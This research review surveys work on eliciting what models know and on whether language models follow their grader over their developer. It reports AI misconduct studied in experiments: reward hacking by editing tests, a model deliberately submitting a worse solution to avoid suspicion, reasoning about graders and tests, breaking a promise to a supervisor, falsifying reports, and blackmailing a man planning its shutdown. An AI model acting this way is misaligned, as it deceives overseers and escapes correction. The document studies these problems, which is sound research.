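An agent could also ask for help when it is unsure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor and whose mistakes may be irreparable. In general, any such agent either asks constantly or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard theory, an algorithm can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Doing nearly as well is a demanding standard, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor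 to approach zero as the run gets longer. This guarantee doesn't cover wax apricots that the mentor would also have served.

In practice, agents struggle to know when to ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand over control to an expert whenever it was uncertain which action to take. The agent always did better than it did without help, but it mostly asked after it had missed the coin and reached the far wall. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Asking when observations were unusual worked about as well as asking at random.

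To find out why, the researchers trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. One saw the game's picture and asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other saw only the features that the agent's network had computed, and asked less often with a coin visible (6.1%) than without (13.4%). It seemed to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. The second helper's behaviour is indirect evidence for this, but the conclusion fits the earlier finding that the coin made no difference to the critic.

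The problem also appears outside CoinRun. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask in 19 environments. No method was best in more than three, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. When they trained helpers on the test conditions, those that saw the raw observations outperformed those that saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities in 15 of the 19 environments. An agent trained only to do its task may therefore discard the information that would show its goal is ambiguous.

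## Experiments on using what a model knows about hidden states

An agent trained only on its task may discard facts its developer cares about, as the CoinRun agent seems to have discarded information about the coin. Large models trained to predict text or video retain much more, including facts that their graders can't observe. If a developer could read those facts out of the model, the developer might be able to use them as the signal that the grader lacks.

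The agent that can feel the difference between real and wax apricots earns the same reward for both, so training favours neither bowl. Suppose the developer finds a quantity inside the agent's network that averages 0.9 when the agent handles real fruit and 0.3 when it handles wax, and adds this quantity to the reward. If the agent picks the real bowl with probability p, the average push towards that bowl is p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.3), or 0.15 when p is one half, even though nobody has inspected the fruit. The hard part is finding such a quantity and knowing that it tracks real apricots.

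### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name and its standard example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video that model scores highest. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks perfect.

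But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must take the tampering into account. The developers could therefore add a second output to the network, called the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the actions. As long as people are right about every training case, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. After undetectable tampering,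 the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues think adding many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than a capable AI can fool. They look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample. This standard is strict, and the example does not show how often training would produce a simulator.

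The theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concern training that depends only on behaviour, so they do not rule out methods that look inside the network, which the paper suggests using to provide feedback. The paper also assumes that the AI and the people share a set of variables, so it does not address the pointers problem.

### Telling real successes from faked ones

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a short Python program. A list contains a diamond object, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". The robber can fake the hardness reading by replacing the diamond with a hard rock, and other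 code can fake the other two.

The measurements are always right in the trusted part of the data, but in the untrusted part all three are sometimes positive even though the diamond is gone. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements in both parts, then looked for a score that separates real successes from fakes without using information about whether the diamond was really there in any untrusted example. They judged each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real success scores higher than a randomly chosen fake, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

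One of their methods uses failed tampering to detect successful tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, somebody has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activations to distinguish these mixed cases from trusted ones. They then applied it to cases where all the measurements were positive, hoping that successful tampering produces activations similar to those from failed tampering.

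This probe worked best where tampering left traces. On the vault dataset, it and three other methods clearly beat simple baselines. A second dataset contains stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target and may deceive its auditor instead. The probe outperformed the other methods there but was far from perfect, while some classifiers trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank fakes above genuine examples. On a third dataset, about revising texts, the probe again beat the baselines but scored far below a classifier trained on the true answers.

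The fourth dataset is the closest to a problem developers already have. Its measurements are test results, and the task is to judge whether a program is correct. The baselines did better than all the specialised methods. The model may have been unable to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, since its AUROC for predicting individual test results was only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the vault's measurements. There is also no tampering to detect when an incorrect program happens to pass its tests.

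### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, it was often unclear whether the model knew the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made this easier to check in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned 96 models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 types of question.

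They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. As in the vault example, a probe could fit the training data by tracking either the correct answer or what the model was about to say. The best probe mostly tracked the correct answer. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts, so it recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the name changed but the questions did not get harder, the best method recovered 89%.

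Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. This rule doesn't require answers to Bob's questions.

They also tested contrast-consistent search, which looks for a pattern that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, and needs almost no labels. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions. The method is attractive mainly because it can use questions nobody can answer, but here those questions made it worse. With more varied wording, its score on one model fell from 67% to about zero.

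A less ambitious approach is to detect when a model's prediction has an unusual cause. Developers can then learn which answers not to trust, but not what the right answers are. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes this for the vault, to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that somebody will tamper with the cameras. Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

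These experiments show that a model can keep representing the truth while it gives a different answer. But the models had probably learned most of the truth in pretraining, and learned the mistakes from fine-tuning that changed few parameters. In the models compared, the best probes recovered 76% of the gap after this kind of fine-tuning and 69% after fine-tuning that could change all the parameters. Long training on a flawed signal might reduce what probes can recover even further.

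### Has the probe found the truth?

A probe, or a training method that uses no labels, may pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. In another test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The methods were less accurate when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

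Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets with almost no wrong or malicious examples, and questions with no objective answer. No method reliably did well on any of these challenges. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only sometimes.

Still, a model's knowledge can exceed that of the people grading it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested this with the task of deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators reached about 60% accuracy. A method that searches for labels that the model can predict from one another reached 80% without human labels, as high as training on the true answers. But when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the same method did no better than guessing. It can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model, so it is more promising for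 goals about familiar things than for a developer's more unusual goals.

Even truth may not have a single representation in a model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, and each reached an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of data. Probes transferred well between five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user against its own knowledge. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lie scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, so it mostly ranked falsehoods above truths. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each, but developers can only include types they have thought of. Sycophancy was more separate from the other types in chat models than in their base models, so chat training seems to affect how a model represents truth.

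How well a probe works also depends on the form of the text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight earlier probes on models playing characters who make false claims, and found that a probe trained on standalone factual statements can perform poorly in a chat.

Developers can sometimes elicit knowledge without looking inside a model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word by examining its activations and, separately, by studying its responses. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques involved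 writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The researchers could check what they recovered because they had planted the secrets, but nobody can do this for a fact that no person knows.

### Extra sensors during training

A developer can also measure the hidden state during training and remove the sensor afterwards. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm's normal controller left the pan there, and a safety filter was supposed to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filter relied on a learned world model, which predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action. In the table, brightness in the infrared image stands for temperature, and 0.75 counts as overheating.

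| What the world model received | What it learned to predict | Trials in which the filter lifted the pan | Brightness when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | Colour images | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared images | Both | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour images | Both | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The researchers used the infrared camera to label each moment as safe or unsafe, so even the filter in the top row learned from labels that depended on temperature. It still failed, much as Allchin's agents often failed to learn a hidden state that determined their reward. Training the filter to predict infrared images as well made it succeed.

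The extra training did not make colour images more informative about temperature. A colour image removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheating, compared with 80% for an infrared image. The world model seems to have learned that lifting a pan cools it, but not how to tell how hot the pan is. The filter therefore intervened earlier and at less consistent temperatures than one with an infrared camera.

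In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A world model with only a colour camera predicted a spill chance below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened once in 50 trials. The researchers then made both controllers cautious enough to let through about 12% of spills. Both poured from 14% of the full bottles, but the controller with the touch sensor poured from 60% of the empty ones, compared with 18% for the one without it. A cautious controller can prevent most spills without knowing whether the bottle is full, but it then also refuses many harmless actions.

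### A few costly checks or many cheap ones

Full inspections are expensive, so a developer has to decide how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice with language models that answer yes-or-no questions. A correct label cost an imaginary $1, and a less reliable one, produced by a small language model, cost $0.10. They trained a larger model first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget:

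| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257 and a mix of 90% cheap labels, about half the money goes to each kind of label. The cheap labels teach the model what the task is, and the correct ones then improve its answers. With a budget of $65, putting two example questions in the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, probably because it made the task clearer to the model. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a test of general knowledge, a few hundred correct labels drew out most of what a model with 70 billion parameters knew, but they didn't reliably do this for a model with 8 billion.

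This suggests that a small number of full inspections can help a lot if the model already represents the answer. But the other labels came from a weaker model, whose mistakes probably varied from question to question. A camera that can't distinguish wax from fruit makes the same mistake every time, and more pictures from it won't help. The full inspections would then have to include some wax apricots, or nothing in training would favor the right interpretation.

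### Rewarding the probe's output

Roger and colleagues hope to use a model's knowledge to train it as well as to detect tampering. In *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, a post about their work, they argue that developers could train an AI not to tamper with measurements if they could reliably tell whether it knows it has done so.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with rewards from probes to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model makes up). One set of probes found factual claims in the model's text and estimated which were false. The model then decided whether to keep, retract or correct each suspicious claim, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections as part of the reward. The labels for training the probes came from a larger model that could search the web to check claims. Each reward cost about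 90 times less with the probes than with the larger model.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The original model, without reinforcement learning, hallucinated roughly 31% less with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Probes provided a useful reward in this experiment, but much of the benefit came from using them as monitors.

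When training rewards a probe's output, that output becomes another measurement in the training signal. In the apricot example, the probe averaged 0.9 for real fruit and 0.3 for wax. If the agent later finds soap apricots, and the probe averages 0.95 for them, the push from soap towards real fruit is p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.95). This is negative, so training favours soap. The probe adds the difference between fruit and wax to the training signal, but the signal still omits any difference that the probe misses or gets wrong.

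Researchers can take some precautions. During training, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that updates to the trained model could not change the activations the probes read, but this also prevents the reward from drawing on anything the model learns later. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a probe to train models whose written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers. The probe detects whether a hint in the question affected the answer, and a second measure, kept out of training, tests this through the model's behaviour. If only the probe's reading improved, the researchers would know that training had fitted the probe and not the property it was meant to measure.

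## Experiments on whether language models follow the grader or the developer

A probe can show that a model represents a fact, but not how the model uses it. Researchers can also change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. This was impossible with the CoinRun agent, which had no concept of a grader, but language models learn about graders, unit tests and reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins.

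Suppose a coding model always does what its developer wants, and the grader always rewards that. The model may be trying to do what the developer wants, or it may be reward-seeking, which means that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. It writes the same code either way, so we can't tell which by watching it under these conditions. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That improvement, like the drop in deleted tests, is consistent with either kind of model.

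### What models write about their graders

Some models mention their graders in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of the reasoning model o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about reward, grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. For example, a model told to record sensor readings might reason about how a scoring program will judge its log.

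Metagaming became more common over this training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. One narrower form of it, remarking that the task looks like an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

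Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one test, this reasoning increased over training when the researchers told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when they said that a score below the threshold would block it.

Safety training had very uneven effects. The table compares the last of these checkpoints with the o3 that OpenAI released:

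| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Answering questions when a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Reporting readings that exceed a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the apparent success in the last row means that the model now behaves well for good reasons or that it has stopped writing its metagaming down. In actual use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of turns in a separate ChatGPT sample.

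*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* collects several similar observations from system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it. A monitor that reads the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Another Claude model, Mythos, obtained the correct answers without authorisation and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

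For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. But Anthropic's system card describes the changes in behaviour as mostly superficial, affecting style and presentation, and reports no serious rise in misbehaviour. Much of the model's awareness of the grader seemed to be a passive belief that somebody would grade the work.

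A model's written reasoning is evidence of reward-seeking, but a poor measure of how much the model seeks reward. A model can reason about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards, or follow the grader without mentioning it. In one of the o3 tests, reasoning about oversight increased considerably while the rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

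In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, published a method for measuring reward-seeking that doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes fine-tuning a model on invented documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, all written as though some claim were true. The model comes to believe the claim much as it believes what it read in pretraining.

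The invented facts are mostly about Python style: whether to build a list with a compact expression (a list comprehension) or a longer for-loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or stop when one occurs. Neither option is more correct, so a change in the model's style probably reflects somebody's preference. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer and never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

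Researchers at Anthropic had already used documents in a related way. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wanted to build a model with a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, so that others could practise uncovering it. They used documents to teach a model what reward models supposedly prefer, and the model generalized to behave accordingly. The experiment shows that a language model can have such an objective. Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces one.

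Teaching a model one preference at a time did not work. In an early trial, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then had it read documents about an invented EU law in favour of list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want everyone to comply with the law, so it wrote list comprehensions to please them. Similarly, a model that learns what its grader likes may assume that users like it too.

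The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and the developer D prefers its opposite, ¬f. Another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that contain f, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

Suppose f is the list comprehension. If the first copy uses it in 90% of answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 points, which means that the model follows the grader more than the developer. A negative gap would mean the opposite.

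When the researchers average over several features, they replace each rate R with its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5.

In a simple additive model, the gap measures how much more strongly the grader's preference affects the choice than the developer's does. Let b be the log-odds of a list comprehension from habit alone. Suppose the grader's preference adds g when it favours comprehensions and subtracts g when it doesn't, and the developer's preference adds or subtracts d in the same way. The two copies then have log-odds of b + g − d and b − g + d, so habit cancels out and the gap is 2(g − d). A gap of zero can mean that neither preference matters or that both matter equally.

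The full experiment used four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and, as a control, the invented EU law, which the model should have little reason to care about. Each side of a contrast had about 4,600 documents totaling 10 million tokens.

### Models with a known aim

The researchers first tested their method on models they had trained to favour one authority, because nobody knows in advance whom a real model is trying to please. They made one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that favoured the grader, one that favoured users and one that favoured the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the favoured authority every time. For the version that favoured the grader, for example, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

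On three other kinds of task, the version trained to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version, not the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the training had to work against that. This training moved the gap towards users in all four kinds of task, so the method seems better at detecting a change in a model than at giving an absolute score.

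The documents also weaken the preferences they are meant to measure. The three versions sided with their favoured authority in 67% to 72% of a separate set of conflicts before reading the documents, and in 37% to 46% afterwards. They still sided with it about three times as often as with either of the other authorities.

A less artificial test used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The documents never mentioned this trick. On the choice between list comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was:

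| Model | Original | Trained to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference in size. Learning only to edit test files would not lead a model to use the quotation marks a grader favors. The result for gpt-oss-120b therefore suggests that reward hacking can teach a model something broader, closer to "find out what the grader wants".

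### Broken promises in o3

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions per pair. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets placed the coding within a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

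Averaged over all 14, the grader's advantage over each of the other three authorities grew from the first checkpoint to the last. Allowing for sampling noise, the probability of an increase was 1.000 for each. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. In the simple model, this means the grader's pull rose relative to that of the other authorities, which would not happen if later checkpoints merely obeyed documents more.

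The trend was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 0.17.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could finish only with a particular editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise:

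| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The gap was also small early and large late in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at about the same 87% rate before it read any documents, so the belief that graders reward completion did not make an honest model dishonest. The large change came when the model learned that the grader wanted honesty. It became honest even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. This raises a different concern for developers, because it suggests that good behaviour in a test may last only as long as the model thinks somebody is grading it for that behaviour.

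### Objections to the trend

The increase did not appear when the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Both the early and the late checkpoint followed the grader more often, but the late one's gaps were not consistently larger. With the preferences in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while its advantage over the leadership went from 50 to 48. With the preferences elsewhere in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

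Højmark and colleagues think models can tell from the prompt that they are being tested. A model shown an explicit conflict between its grader and its developer may then give the answer it predicts the evaluator wants. They have some evidence for this from GPT-5.5, a later model. Adding a prompt line that hints at a hidden task changed its gaps from +19 and +40 points to −9 and −5. The late o3 checkpoint also followed instructions less well in general, which would shrink any gap that depends on reading the prompt.

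This explanation is plausible, but part of the argument is circular. They distrust the prompt-based result partly because it doesn't show the increase they expected, but the experiment was supposed to test whether that increase occurs. The models with known aims and the reward hackers are better reasons to trust the document method, because in those cases the answer was known independently of the measurement.

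The grader's advantage might also have grown because the late checkpoint recalls the documents more often while it works. Among the longest chains of thought in the ten dilemma tasks, the share in which the model mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers kept only samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the grader's advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter kept no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on any of the ten tasks, so the comparison relies on a small and unusual part of the data.

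The models may also have followed the grader without weighing its preferences against anyone else's. In their reasoning, they mentioned the grader's preferences far more than other parties', such as the leadership's view on quotation marks, which they almost never brought up. In some transcripts about the broken promise, the late checkpoint did recall both preferences and followed the grader's, but the researchers picked those transcripts as illustrations. The models may also think of graders more easily because the tasks involve code. Højmark and colleagues proposed checking this by setting the grader against the official Python style guide, but had not yet done so.

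Another limitation is that the trend has been found only in o3, in a single training run that outsiders can't examine because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints. The first published attempt to find the effect in another model, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), failed. It tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Olmo's training may never have produced the tendency, or the documents may not have had their intended effect on the model. Højmark and colleagues had warned about this ambiguity because they had to revise their own documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

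Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. The questions they will study include whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight.

The method also assumes that models believe the documents. A search through about 80,000 samples found only one in which a model wondered whether what it had learned was a red herring, though a search of written reasoning can't find doubts that a model doesn't write down. Other work suggests that such beliefs may be shallow. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that beliefs taught through documents did not protect models against the wider misalignment that can follow from reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues are unsure that the method will work on more capable models, which may notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs.

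### What reward hacking can lead to

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that a model rewarded for hacking its training tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. One explanation is that the hacks teach the model to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the job. The gap for gpt-oss-120b rose 53 points after it learned to reward-hack, which fits that explanation.

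A partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the hack during training. The hack then follows instructions, so rewarding it doesn't teach the model to defy them. This changes the instructions but not the reward, so its effect is further evidence that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya, however, found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning when they ran two of MacDiarmid and colleagues' evaluations on the o3 checkpoints. The model never took on a villainous persona, and successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout this part of training. Yet the model reasoned more about graders, and the grader had more influence on its choices. A model can apparently learn to attend to its grader without first learning to cheat, so a developer who looks only for successful hacks could miss this change.

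### The grader, the developer and the world

These experiments do not show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The difference matters for correcting the model. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that the case for expecting resistance to further training is strongest for a reward-seeker that pleases its overseers now to achieve something later.

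The results don't meet the conditions Turner set for his prediction to be wrong. The late checkpoint followed the grader well over 70% of the time in the promise experiment, but not across varied tasks, and it deceived a supervisor in the story, not its grader. The trend supports his later view that reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that a language model already has.

As evidence about goals for unobserved states, these experiments are limited mainly because they compare two sets of preferences, the grader's and the developer's. A model that writes double quotation marks because OpenAI's leadership likes them is still acting on somebody's preference rather than on a goal about the world. In the apricot example, such an experiment would test whether the agent would rather please the person with the button or the person who built the kitchen, but it wouldn't show whether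 the agent wants the apricot to be real.

The same method could test that question more directly. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the grader checks code for a certain hidden fault, and teach another copy that no grader, user or developer will find out about the fault. If fixing the fault takes extra work, a model that cares only about approval should fix it only in the first case, while a model that wants working code should fix it in both.

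## Experiments on stating the goal in words

Developers can train a model on invented documents that describe what its grader or developer prefers, or what the model itself should care about. Early writers on sensory reward hardly considered this method. They pictured an agent that has to get its goals from a camera and a button. A language model, by contrast, begins its later training with a concept of apricots learned from text, and that text also describes wax fruit, forged paintings and frauds that nobody discovered for years.

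Learning to predict text helps a model form such concepts. To predict how a story about a forged painting continues, a model has to keep track of which painting is genuine, even when every character is fooled. Training on prediction therefore favours models that track what is true in the story separately from what the characters believe. Later training on descriptions, reasons and stories can tie the model's behaviour to one of these concepts.

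Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The assistant serves real apricots, even when nobody can tell." Before training, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "real" and "convincing" as the word after "serves". The push towards "real" is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When a person who couldn't tell the fruit apart gave the reward, the average push towards real apricots was zero. Training still depends only on what somebody recorded, but a recorded sentence can describe a fact that nobody measured. Using a sentence can also save the developer from having to locate the right variable in the model by hand, which is one part of the pointers problem. But the push acts on the model's prediction of a sentence, and only experiments can show whether its behaviour changes too.

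### Teaching reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of this at Anthropic. Earlier tests had put Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could protect themselves or their assigned goal by acting unethically. In one, the model learns from emails that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In another, it can sabotage research, and in the third, it can frame somebody for a crime.

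The researchers think the models misbehaved mainly because their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned about how AIs behave from text, including science fiction. In a version of the sabotage dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

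The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of example conversations. In the first set, an assistant faced dilemmas structured like the test and did not misbehave. For the second, the researchers generated the answers with an extra instruction, such as to weigh the role of AI agents carefully and act openly, then removed the instruction before training. These answers also discussed the ethics of the choice. In the third set, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asked how far automatic defences should be able to act without human approval.

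| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in that audit. Anthropic had also used the test-like dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison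 is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The test results support this, since adding reasons cut misbehaviour from 15% to 3%. The audit results are harder to interpret, because the larger set of test-like dilemmas seems to have included reasons too. The advice may have carried over better because it covered more varied situations or because its answers were better. Claude rewrote each of those answers, as the last step in preparing the advice, to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

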